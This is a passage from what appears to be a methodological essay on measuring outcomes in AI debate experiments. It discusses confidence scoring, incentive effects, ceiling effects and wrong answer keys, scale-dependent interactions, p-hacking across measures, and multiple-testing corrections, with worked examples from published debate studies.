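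Correcting each judge separately takes even more data. Michael and colleagues had 413 trials, about 22 per participant, which leaves a standard error of 8 or 9 points on a judge's accuracy even before dividing the trials by confidence. Khan and colleagues collected 2,362 judgments while refining their procedure, about 110 for each of the 21 judges. They could fit corrections to those judgments and apply them to the 953 in the main test, but they would need to check that the judges' habits had stayed the same, because the earlier rounds used different models and instructions.

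Comparing corrected scores shows how well judges could tell true answers from false ones, but not whether anyone could trust the confidence they reported. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges of consultancies had a Brier score of 0.335. They were right 60% of the time, so a good correction would bring their score down to 0.24 or lower. Debate's score was already 0.231 and had less room to improve, so much of its advantage might disappear. But a supervisor relying on the original numbers would have been misled far more often after consultancy than after debate. Researchers interested in that risk should report the uncorrected scores as well.

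### Does paying for honest reports help?

The students in the urn experiment had a financial reason to report honestly. Danz and colleagues used a common method, the binarized scoring rule, which gives participants a chance to win a prize, here $8. The chance equals one minus the Brier score, so honest reports maximize it. Because the prize is fixed, people who dislike risk should have no reason to hedge.

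If the chance of red is 80%, a student who honestly reports 80% wins 84% of the time. Reporting 70% lowers that by one percentage point, worth eight cents, and reporting 60% lowers it to 80%. But reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the draw picked, and some students said they stayed at 50% for this reason.

When the true chance was not 50%, students misreported it 53% of the time. Of these false reports, 54% were too close to 50% and 33% were too extreme. Another group was told only that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning, without seeing the payment numbers. They made fewer false reports and showed no systematic pull towards 50%. A third group started without the numbers but learned about the payments from feedback after each round, and they made more false reports as they learned.

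These distortions can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition in two versions. When participants didn't see the payment figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, and this helped explain why more men chose to compete. When participants saw the figures, the difference in confidence disappeared. Confidence reports biased towards 50% could hide a difference between debate and consultancy in the same way.

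Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. However, slides by the economists Healy and Kagel report very few false answers to easy questions, even when participants could see the incentives. They found that the original result was sensitive to the design of the screen, and they attribute false answers to harder questions to confusion and mistakes. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a repeat of the experiment with new data. It finished in October 2025, but the entry gives no results. For now, the risk of showing people a scoring formula depends on how the researcher presents it.

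During training, Khan and colleagues showed their debate judges a score based on squared error, and many judges wrongly concluded that the best strategy was always to report maximum confidence. The researchers then removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them play a calibration game for one to two hours. The judges earned $35 an hour whatever confidence they reported. Michael and colleagues instead used a visible score and a leaderboard. Neither study compared its approach with another, so we can't tell how much either approach affected the confidence judges reported.

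The second payment scheme in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues significantly changed where judges placed the slider. But the researchers had also told judges that deciding when to abstain was an important part of the task, so money may not have been the only cause.

Payment can make people take more care. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found that paying people for performance reduced disagreement between their inflation forecasts by a third. But in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, 190researchblog describes an online comparison in which carefully designed payments did not always produce better data than simply asking. Debate researchers can tell judges that honest reports earn the best score and give them practice. They can also use the same incentives in every condition, because otherwise they couldn't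 separate the effect of the incentives from the effect of debate.

### Is accuracy the sturdier measure?

Accuracy has the advantage of depending only on which side of 50% a judge finishes. A judge can halve the distance between every report and 50%, or report 95% confidence in every verdict, without changing its accuracy. In the urn experiment, 53% of reports about chances other than 50% were wrong, but only about 7% were on the wrong side of 50%. Most of the errors would therefore have affected a Brier score but not accuracy. Accuracy also needs no cap or correction, and one very confident mistake counts no more than any other.

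The case for scored confidence is that researchers can reduce much of the noise in judges' reports. Comparing each judge's own results across conditions removes chance differences between the judges in each condition, and recalibration corrects stable habits in how judges report confidence. The noise in accuracy is harder to remove, because a record of verdicts doesn't show which judges were nearly undecided.

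Overconfidence is just a nuisance when people will act on the verdict alone. If a supervisor will rely on the stated confidence, the experiment needs to measure overconfidence too, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

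## How do ceilings and floors distort comparisons?

Near the limits of a measure, a real improvement produces only a small difference in results. A study of very accurate judges therefore needs several times as many trials. A finding that debate helps one group more than another may also depend on the scale used to measure the improvement. Errors in the answer key make both problems worse. If even 4% of the official answers are wrong, the Brier score can lose its advantage over accuracy.

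### Chance, perfection and faulty questions

A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, and no judge can be right more than 100% of the time. Faulty questions lower that ceiling. If the official answer is wrong, a judge who finds the truth gets no credit for it. If both answers are equally defensible, even a judge who knows the whole story can only guess which one the question writer preferred.

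Michael and colleagues estimated this ceiling from the debaters' ratings of the official answers, which were completely arguable in 10% of cases and wrong or probably wrong in 3%. Counting each arguable answer as half right lowers the ceiling by five percentage points, and counting the others as wrong lowers it by another three, to 92%. The published estimate is about 92.5%, presumably because the researchers used unrounded percentages.

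The true ceiling may be higher. Judges had to pick the answer marked as correct, and Michael and his co-authors point out that debaters could sometimes guess the intended answer even when they disagreed with it. Their review of the judges' mistakes also suggests a higher ceiling. Their percentages imply that judges got about 24 human debates wrong, and the researchers attributed three of those mistakes to bad questions. Including the mistakes they attributed to fine differences in meaning or to an answer the story only implied brings the total to at most six. If judges could have avoided all the others, the ceiling would be about 96%.

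Researchers can allow for chance and the ceiling by rescaling accuracy:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%).

A value of 0 means guessing, and 1 means doing as well as the questions allow. For human debate and human consultancy, the results are:

| Assumed ceiling | Debate (84%) | Consultancy (74%) | Share of avoidable errors that debate removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 54% |
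| 96% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45% |
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 38% |

Rescaling changes how much room for improvement appears to remain, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for debate, because it multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same factor.

Khan and colleagues use a similar formula for language model judges, called "performance gap recovered". Its lower limit is the accuracy of judges who see only the question and the answers, and its upper limit is the accuracy of judges who can read the text. For human judges, the lower limit is 60%, because some answers are easy to guess from their wording. For the upper limit, they cite an accuracy of 89% among people who had read the text, but they expect the true figure for their own questions to be higher. With limits of 60% and 89%, debate recovers 97% of the gap. But pooling six human verdicts per question raised accuracy to as much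 as 98%, so the upper limit must be above 89%. With an upper limit of 98%, debate recovers 74% of the gap.

### Equal gains in points can be unequal gains in knowledge

A rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both gains of ten percentage points. Other scales treat them very differently:

| Change in accuracy | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
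| 85% to 95% | 67% | 1.21 | 1.22 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong verdicts, and d′ is the strength of the evidence in the model of a calibrated judge. On either scale, the gain near the ceiling is more than twice as large.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem using a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, so whether the two changes are equal depends on whether the driver cares about speed or time.

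The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose that debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% among inexperienced judges and from 85% to 92% among experienced ones. The inexperienced judges gain more in percentage points (10 against 7), but the experienced judges gain more in log-odds (0.71 against 0.44). If the experienced judges' accuracy had risen only to 90%, the two gains in log-odds would have been almost equal.

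The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points are best for predicting how many extra verdicts will be correct. Finding out which group learned more from the debate requires a scale that reflects learning, and nobody knows exactly how learning translates into accuracy.

### When does debate really help one group more?

Statisticians say there is an interaction when the effect of one thing, such as debate, depends on another, such as the judge's experience. Loftus (1978) worked out which interactions depend on the choice of scale in *On interpretation of interactions*. In his example, people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct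 answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two implied faster forgetting in the condition with the larger drop, one implied equal forgetting, and one implied faster forgetting in the other condition.

If we know only that better memory means more correct answers, we can be certain the interaction is real only when the lines on a graph cross or touch. In a debate experiment, they would cross if one group were more accurate than the other after consultancy but less accurate after debate, or if debate helped one group and harmed the other. No change of scale that keeps the results in the same order can remove such a pattern.

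In the calibrated-judge model, each extra unit of evidence adds fewer points of accuracy as accuracy rises above 50%. Loftus shows that for curves of this shape, if the better group gains more points, it must also have gained more on the underlying scale. If the weaker group gains more points, we can't tell which group learned more, so finding that debate adds the most points for the weakest judges doesn't show that they learned the most from it.

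Checking only for results close to 0% or 100% is not enough. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that the same problem arises with reaction times far from any limit. They also surveyed psychologists and reviewed textbooks and published studies, and found that the issue was not widely known. Rohrer and Arslan warn in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale when outcomes have only two values or when a scale has a floor and a ceiling, both of which are true of accuracy.

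*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an interaction of this kind, in which debate helped judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 more than it helped sceptical ones:

| Judges | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 55.9% | 71.1% | 15.2 | 0.66 |
| Sceptical | 64.3% | 69.0% | 4.7 | 0.21 |

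Sceptical judges were more accurate after consultancy and mainstream judges were more accurate after debate. Because the lines cross, changing the scale can't remove the interaction from these averages. The crossing could still be due to chance, since it depends on mainstream judges doing 2.1 points better after debate, which is about half a standard error. Loftus warns that sample averages can cross when the true averages do not.

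The difference was significant among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not among sceptical ones (p = 0.2). The study's direct test of the interaction gave an odds ratio of 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), where 1 would mean that debate helped both groups equally. This is only weak evidence that debate helped mainstream judges more.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning to overall differences. A study with two groups and two conditions has three effects: the overall difference between conditions, the overall difference between groups, and the interaction. They argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the COVID-19 study, the smallest effect is the overall difference between groups, with sceptical judges about three points more accurate.

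### Does scoring confidence help near the ceiling?

Suppose that judges are right in 94% of consultancies and 97% of debates. Accuracy has little room to rise, but judges could still become more confident in their correct answers, so the Brier and log scores might seem to be the solution. In the calibrated-judge model, they help less than they do in the middle of the range:

| Accuracy in the two conditions | Gain in d′ | Trials per group: accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
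|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% and 84% | 0.70 | 255 | 170 | 170 |
| 94% and 97% | 0.65 | 745 | 550 | 530 |

These illustrative counts assume ideal judges and the same 80% power and 5% significance level as before. Debate strengthens the evidence by nearly the same amount in both rows, but the study near the ceiling needs about three times as many trials. Using the Brier score reduces the number of trials by about a quarter near the ceiling, compared with a third in the middle of the range.

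The saving shrinks because it comes mainly from undecided judges, who are rare near the ceiling. When judges are 94% accurate, only about 3% of their final credences lie between 40% and 60%, compared with about a fifth when they are 74% accurate. Most of the remaining variation comes from confident mistakes, which also count heavily in the Brier score.

### What wrong labels do to each score

A faulty answer key limits the Brier and log scores as well as accuracy. Suppose that 7.5% of the official answers are wrong and that a judge always finds the true answer. The judge's accuracy is 92.5%, and their scores depend on the confidence they report:

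| Reported confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.925 | 0.069 | −0.38 |
| 95% | 0.925 | 0.070 | −0.39 |
| 99% | 0.925 | 0.074 | −0.51 |
| 99.9% | 0.925 | 0.075 | −0.75 |

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the average log score was about −0.76 without the penalty for extra rounds. Because the answer key had so many errors, a judge who knew every correct answer and reported 99.9% confidence would hardly have scored better.

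Wrong labels also hide differences between conditions. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a judge would otherwise have an accuracy of a, the recorded accuracy is

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a.

Differences in accuracy therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e. For the Brier score, let B be the score the judge would get with a correct key. A wrong label replaces (1 − p)² with p². In the calibrated model, the average of 1 − p is 2B, so the average of p² is 1 − 4B + B, or 1 − 3B. The recorded Brier score is then

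(1 − e)B + e(1 − 3B) = e + (1 − 4e)B.

When 7.5% of labels are wrong, differences shrink by 15% in accuracy and by 30% in the Brier score. The effect on the Brier score is larger because well-informed judges are more confident in the truth, so a wrong label penalizes them more. Wrong labels also add random variation to both measures.

| Accuracy with a correct key | Wrong labels | Trials per group: accuracy | Brier score |
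|---|---|---|---|
| 78% and 90% | 0% | 150 | 100 |
| 78% and 90% | 3% | 185 | 165 |
| 78% and 90% | 7.5% | 255 | 350 |
| 94% and 97% | 0% | 745 | 550 |
| 94% and 97% | 3% | 1,320 | 1,680 |
| 94% and 97% | 7.5% | 2,420 | 4,770 |

If 7.5% of the labels are wrong, judges who are actually right 78% and 90% of the time have recorded accuracies of 74% and 84%, the same as in the study by Michael and his co-authors. In that comparison, the Brier score loses its advantage over accuracy when about 4% of the labels are wrong. Near the ceiling, it loses that advantage when between 1% and 2% are wrong. The estimate that scored confidence requires a third fewer trials therefore holds only if nearly all the labels are correct.

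These calculations assume that wrong labels are random and that judges ignore possible errors in the answer key. If judges knew that 7.5% of the labels were wrong and lowered their confidence accordingly, the Brier score would need about 240 trials, roughly the same as accuracy, instead of 350.

The log score can even favour the worse condition. With 7.5% wrong labels and no cap on confidence, judges whose true accuracy is 94% average −0.74, while judges whose true accuracy is 97% average −0.88. The better judges are almost certain more often, so they receive a larger penalty when a label is wrong. Capping confidence at 99% restores the correct order, but the difference between the two groups is less than half what it would be with correct labels.

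### Judges who do worse than chance

The 50% floor applies to judges who guess, but a judge who believes a dishonest consultant can do worse. A judge who always agrees with the consultant averages 50%, the same as guessing, but is wrong in every trial where the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

The published figures for the COVID-19 study let us separate the two kinds of trial:

| Consultant argues for | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
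|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Both combined | 448 | 61% | 60% |

Consultancy made judges much more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when the consultant was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed. An accuracy of 37% is almost four standard errors below chance if we treat the sessions as independent.

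These judges agreed with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference only slightly. A judge with the same ability but no tendency to agree would be right about 63% of the time in both kinds of session, according to a standard calculation that assumes normally distributed evidence. Telling judges to be less trusting would therefore have made their accuracy more even between the two kinds of session, but would have raised average accuracy by only a few points.

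Splitting the sessions also shows where mainstream and sceptical judges differed. When the consultant was right, mainstream judges were right 86% of the time and sceptical judges 82%. When the consultant was wrong, the figures were 29% and 47%. Debate's lead was therefore larger among mainstream judges mostly because wrong consultants misled them more often. This pattern was noticed after the fact, so a new experiment would need to test it.

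Judges in the other experiments did better against dishonest consultants. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 60% of consultancies where a human argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 78%, giving equal weight to consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one. Even if judges were always right with the first group, they must have been right at least 56% of the time with the second.

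As consultants become more persuasive, average accuracy falls toward 50% and then levels off, because judges' correct answers in trials with a right consultant offset their errors in the other trials. Accuracy with wrong consultants can fall to 0%. Reporting only the average could therefore hide most of the harm that a very persuasive consultant does.

### Designing around the limits

A small pilot can show whether the questions leave room for improvement. If judges are right in 90% of 50 pilot consultancies, the standard error is about four points, which is precise enough to show that the questions are too easy. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments before their main test. In all of them, judges who read the debates as transcripts were right between 86% and 92% of the time, so even a much better form of debate could have raised accuracy by only about ten points.

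Checking the questions may save more trials than changing the measure. If 7.5% of the labels in the study by Michael and colleagues were wrong, correcting them would have reduced the number of trials needed when judges are scored by accuracy from 255 per group to about 150, or to about 210 if only 3% were wrong. Khan and his co-authors kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. They also removed easy questions, which at least half of the readers given 45 seconds with the text had answered correctly. For the human experiments, they then read every question and removed those that made no sense with only two answers.

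Researchers who compare groups can report the results in both percentage points and log-odds. If debate helps one group more on only one of these scales, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. They should also report consultancy results separately for consultants who argue for the right answer and those who argue for the wrong one.

Removing questions because of how the judges answered them creates a new bias. Suppose that judges are right 75% of the time in both debate and consultancy, that all the questions are equally difficult, and that four judges see each question in consultancy. A researcher drops every question that all four got right, considering it too easy. This removes 32% of the questions, and accuracy in consultancy falls to 63% on the rest. Accuracy in debate stays at 75%, so debate appears to be 12 points better.

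Removing bad questions after the experiment can have a similar effect. When Michael and colleagues looked for causes of error, they examined only the trials that judges got wrong, and blamed bad questions for the errors in about three debates and one consultancy. They did not remove these trials. Doing so would have raised accuracy from 84% to 86% in debate and from 74% to 75% in consultancy, and lowered the p-value from 0.043 to 0.025. But it would have kept any trials in which judges gave the official answer to an equally bad question. A fair check covers every question, uses reviewers who don't know the verdicts, and removes all the trials on any question that fails.

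## What happens when the measure is chosen after the data are seen?

When debate makes no difference, a researcher who reports whichever of accuracy and the Brier score looks better raises the false positive rate from 5% to between 7% and 8%. The increase is small because the two measures usually improve or worsen together. It grows quickly when the researcher can also choose among subgroups, starting points and confidence thresholds. Changing the measure can also change the claim, because better calibration is not the same as better accuracy.

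### How many tests does one dataset contain?

An experiment that records each judge's opening and final credence leaves many decisions open:

| Decision | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy, Brier score, log score, ECE, change in confidence, switches to the right answer |
| Comparison | Final results, or changes since the opening judgment |
| Undecided judges | Count as half right, count as wrong, or leave out |
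| Extreme credences | Cap at 95%, 99% or 99.9% |
| ECE | Number and width of the bins |
| Confidence threshold | All judgments, or only those above 75 or 85 |
| Judges | Everyone, or subgroups by belief or experience |

A researcher can compare accuracy, the Brier score, the log score and ECE either as final results or as changes, which makes eight tests. Change in confidence and switches to the right answer bring the total to ten. Running all ten on the whole group and on two subgroups makes 30, and trying different caps, thresholds or bins adds more. Most of these choices are easy to defend, so a reader who sees only the published test has no reason to suspect there were others.

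### How often would debate seem to work if it did nothing?

If debate and consultancy are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of a significant result. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

That is about 10% for two tests, 23% for five and 79% for 30. About half of these false positives would favour consultancy.

Measures calculated from the same trials are not independent. If the debate group happens to get some easy questions, its accuracy and its Brier score both improve. When two test results have a correlation of 0.8, the second is significant in about 44% of the experiments where the first is, compared with 5% if they are independent. The second test therefore adds fewer new false positives. The table gives the chance of at least one significant result when every pair of tests has the same correlation:

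| Number of tests | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 17% |

In the calibrated-judge model, accuracy and the Brier score correlate at about 0.8 when judges perform near chance and nearly 0.9 when they are 84% accurate. If judges always report the same confidence, the correlation is 1, so choosing between the measures makes no difference. A change in average confidence can be almost unrelated to accuracy, so adding it to the list of possible measures increases the risk more.

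Testing subgroups of judges adds more false positives than testing similar measures, because chance affects different judges independently. Testing all the judges and then each half separately gives a false positive rate of about 11.5%. If the researcher can also choose between accuracy and the Brier score in each group, the rate rises to roughly 16%.

*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) found similar results by simulating 12 kinds of p-hacking, which it defines as anything a researcher does to make a non-significant p-value significant. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcome measures produced false positives about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts. Splitting the sample by one yes-or-no characteristic produced them a little over 10% of the time, as did choosing among four ways of using a continuous variable, such as keeping the full scale or dividing it at the median.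 Choosing a confidence threshold after seeing the results is a similar decision.

Larger samples don't reduce the risk of false positives when researchers choose among outcome measures or subgroups. A p-value already accounts for sample size, so each extra test has a 5% chance of a false positive whether it uses 50 trials or 5,000.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who could choose among outcome measures, add participants after a disappointing result, control for another variable and leave out an experimental condition. With all four options, the false positive rate was 60%, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critique of the paper. The rate is much higher than 9% because the options multiply the number of possible tests. A researcher can test each outcome with or without the extra variable,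 in several combinations of conditions, before and after adding participants.

Each further option usually raises the false positive rate by less than it would alone. In one of Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, trying different rules for excluding outliers raised the rate by 10 percentage points when it was the only option, but by 3.5 points when the researcher had already tried several others.

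It is less clear how much this damages a field. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched published papers automatically and concluded that p-hacking is widespread, but that its effect is probably weak compared with the real effects scientists measure, so it rarely overturns conclusions based on many studies. Only a handful of experiments have studied debate with human judges, so one false positive could matter more there.

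### No one has to be looking for a particular answer

Suppose a team finds that judges are more accurate with debate, but with a p-value of 0.10. Someone correctly points out that accuracy ignores confidence and suggests the Brier score. If the Brier score is significant, the team reports it as the more informative measure, though nobody would have suggested it if accuracy had been significant.

Suppose a team tests accuracy first and looks at the Brier score only when the p-value for accuracy is between 0.05 and 0.20. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.87, the team's false positive rate is about 6.9%, compared with about 7.3% for a team that always checks both. Restricting the second test to near misses hardly lowers the rate, because those are the experiments in which a closely related measure is most likely to give a p-value below 0.05.

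A team can have the same problem after running only one test. If the researchers look at a graph of the results and then decide which measure suits the data, they have in effect compared several measures without formally testing each one. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that there is usually more than one defensible way to analyze data, which makes it easy for researchers to find convincing reasons for a choice afterwards. They do not regard p-hacking as necessarily deliberate.

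### A real effect can support the wrong claim

Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time in both conditions, but always report 95% confidence after consultancy and 75% after debate. Their average Brier scores are 0.273 after consultancy and 0.213 after debate. With 500 trials in each condition, about 80% of experiments would find a significant difference in Brier score. That difference is real, because debate makes these judges less overconfident.

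If the researcher then writes that debate helps people find the right answer, the claim is false even though the test result is correct. Stricter significance thresholds can't prevent this mistake, and a larger experiment only makes the result more convincing. The researcher has to say what improved, which in this case means writing that debate reduced overconfidence.

The hypothesis may also change. For example, a team might test whether debate improves accuracy, find that it doesn't, and write the paper as though it had set out to study calibration. This is called HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. The calibration result may well be real, but testing it requires a new experiment.

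### Sceptical judges in the COVID-19 experiment

The debate experiment on COVID-19 claims shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports several comparisons between debate and consultancy for judges with sceptical views about COVID-19, based on 216 debates and 221 consultancies:

| Comparison among sceptical judges | Consultancy | Debate | Reported p-value |
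|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 64.3% | 69.0% | 0.2 |
| Belief moved towards the truth | 50.2% | 60.2% | 0.03 |
| Changed answer in either direction | 34.8% | 28.2% | 0.13 |
| Rise in confidence among judges who were right before and after | 10.4 | 16.7 | below 0.05 |
| Overall pattern of right and wrong answers before and after | | | 0.39 |

A standard test of the rounded percentages gives p-values of about 0.29 for the first row and 0.036 for the second, close enough that the conclusions don't change. One figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the accuracy difference, which is probably a mistake. These tests treat sessions by the same judge as independent, which probably overstates the evidence.

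The first two rows measure different things. A judge's belief moved towards the truth if their confidence rose in a correct answer or fell in an incorrect one, or if they switched to the correct answer. A judge who went from 90% to 60% confidence in a false answer therefore counts as improved but is still wrong. The data give some support to the claim that debate moved more of the sceptical judges in the right direction, but little to the claim that it led more of them to the right answer.

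The paper's abstract blurs this distinction. It describes debate as helping sceptical judges "move toward accurate views", which is close to the second row, but the figure it gives is the 4.7-point difference in accuracy from the first row.

If someone had picked the best of the five comparisons, its p-value would need to be 0.01 or lower to remain significant after a common correction for multiple tests. The result with p = 0.03 would not meet that threshold. The result reported only as p < 0.05 probably wouldn't either, since the paper elsewhere writes p < 0.01 for stronger results. But Rahman and colleagues published all five results, including the unfavourable ones, and the accuracy difference across all judges is the paper's main finding.

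The paper's description of its methods mentions no registered analysis plan, so readers can't check which comparison the researchers meant to rely on. Some decisions depended on the data. An automatic procedure selected which variables to adjust for, so the statistical model for consultancy adjusted for judges' politics, while the one for debate adjusted for where they lived.

The selection of judges could also affect every measure, and no choice of measure can correct for it. All 68 judges took part in consultancy, but the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those judges might have done better in either condition. The debate group was only slightly more accurate before the sessions, but initial accuracy doesn't show how well someone evaluates arguments.

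### A dispute over macro-F1

Researchers can also disagree about the measure for reasons unrelated to significance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate and consultancy on programming and logic problems. A strong language model proposed a solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In debate, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In consultancy, only the proposer argued.

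The proposer chose its own answer, so the usual even split between right and wrong consultants did not apply. A judge who always agreed would be as accurate as the proposer, which was right 60.8% of the time for one pair of models. Elasky and colleagues therefore preferred macro-F1, the ordinary average of the judge's F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 for "correct" combines the proportion of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the proportion of truly correct solutions that the judge identified. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either proportion is low. The F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way.

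A judge that always agrees gets an F1 of 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378. This judge looks moderately good by accuracy but poor by macro-F1.

In a public discussion of the paper, a reader objected that macro-F1 also depends on how often a judge says "correct". Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One says "correct" half the time and gets a macro-F1 of 0.50. The other says it 90% of the time and gets about 0.40. Both have an accuracy of 50%. If consultancy makes judges more inclined to say "correct", debate could get a higher macro-F1 even when it conveys no extra information.

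The researchers agreed that this was a weakness and checked how much it mattered. For one pair of models on programming problems, the judge's verdict was "correct" in 79.0% of debates and 86.4% of consultancies. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one percentage point. The actual difference was 14 points, so the judge's tendency to answer "correct" explained very little of it.

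They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, plus the share of incorrect ones it rejects, minus 1. A judge that ignores the evidence has an expected J of 0, however often it answers "correct". By then the study included mathematics problems, making eight combinations of models and tasks. J was significantly higher with debate in all five combinations where macro-F1 had shown a benefit. Ordinary accuracy was also significantly higher with debate in those five and in none of the others.

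Debate therefore helped in these cases by either measure, but the benefit looked larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy. For the same pair of models, debate's lead on programming problems was 14 points in macro-F1 and 7.6 in accuracy. On mathematics it was 15.5 points in macro-F1 and 2.5 in accuracy. A reader who saw only the macro-F1 figures could easily overestimate how many more verdicts would be right with debate.

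The researchers chose Youden's J after seeing the data. But because of the reader's objection, they already needed a measure that gives a guessing judge the same score however often it agrees. They therefore had much less freedom than if they had been searching for a favourable measure.

Researchers who use model judges can also change the judge's prompt after seeing the results, because rerunning the judge is easy. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, debate's lead on programming problems fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1. They reported both figures and treated the smaller one as the more dependable estimate.

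### Registering the primary outcome

The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome before collecting data and to judge the main hypothesis by it alone. The false positive rate stays at 5% without a stricter threshold, so the experiment needs no extra trials. The researcher can still report other measures, but as secondary results.

The plan has to specify the analysis as well as the measure. "We will compare Brier scores" leaves open who counts as a judge, whether to adjust for opening credences and how to handle repeated judgments by the same person. A plan that uses ECE must also set the bins, and one that uses the log score must set the cap.

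Researchers who register a measure in advance risk choosing the wrong one. If they register accuracy and debate improves only calibration, their main test will probably find no effect. They can still report the improvement in calibration, but they can't present it as a successful test of the original hypothesis.

A published plan also works only if someone compares it with the paper. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which summarize medical evidence and have published protocols. It found major changes to the outcomes in 46.8% of the reviews. Some of those changes may have been justified, and the figure concerns reviews rather than experiments. They also cite a study of randomized trials in Denmark, which found that researchers had incompletely reported half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes per trial. In a survey, more than 60% of researchers admitted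 leaving out some of their outcome measures. No comparable figures seem to exist for debate experiments.

### Correcting for several tests

Researchers who want to draw conclusions from several measures can use the Holm correction. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is below that threshold, they compare the next with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and so on. They stop at the first p-value that is not below its threshold and treat that result and all the remaining ones as non-significant.

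Elasky and colleagues give the p-values for their five original comparisons of debate with consultancy, so we can follow the procedure:

| Proposer / judge | Task | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | below 0.001 | 0.010 | Significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | below 0.001 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.003 | 0.0167 | Significant |
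| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.234 | 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.930 | | Not significant |

The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. Suppose three of the five real differences are zero. A false positive then requires at least one of those three p-values to be 0.05/3 or lower. Each has a one-in-sixty chance of being that low, so the total chance can't exceed 3/60, or 5%, however closely related the tests are.

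Researchers still have to decide which tests belong together. The same paper divides about 30 comparisons into several exploratory groups. If all 30 were in one group, the first threshold would be 0.0017, and the result with p = 0.003 would pass only if at least 14 smaller p-values had passed first. The grouping can therefore matter as much as the correction, so researchers should also settle it in advance.

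Carro and colleagues named accuracy as their primary measure and applied the Holm correction both within and across their experimental procedures. The improvement among people who read a debate alone remained statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.028 after correction and about 0.003 in a standard test without it. In the group that later discussed the debate, accuracy had already risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading. Those percentages imply 21 switches to the right answer and 7 away from it, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.013. The corrected value was 0.118, so if the gain was real, the correction caused the researchers to miss it.

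Correcting for multiple tests also reduces the number of trials that scored confidence might save. In the calibrated-judge model's comparison of 74% with 84% accuracy, the Brier score needs 170 trials per group without a correction. It needs about 205 if the result must pass the first Holm threshold for two tests, and about 250 for five, which is almost as many as accuracy needs without a correction. If the researcher stays at 170 trials per group, power falls from 80% to 71% with two tests and 59% with five.

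### Two ways to pay less for a second measure

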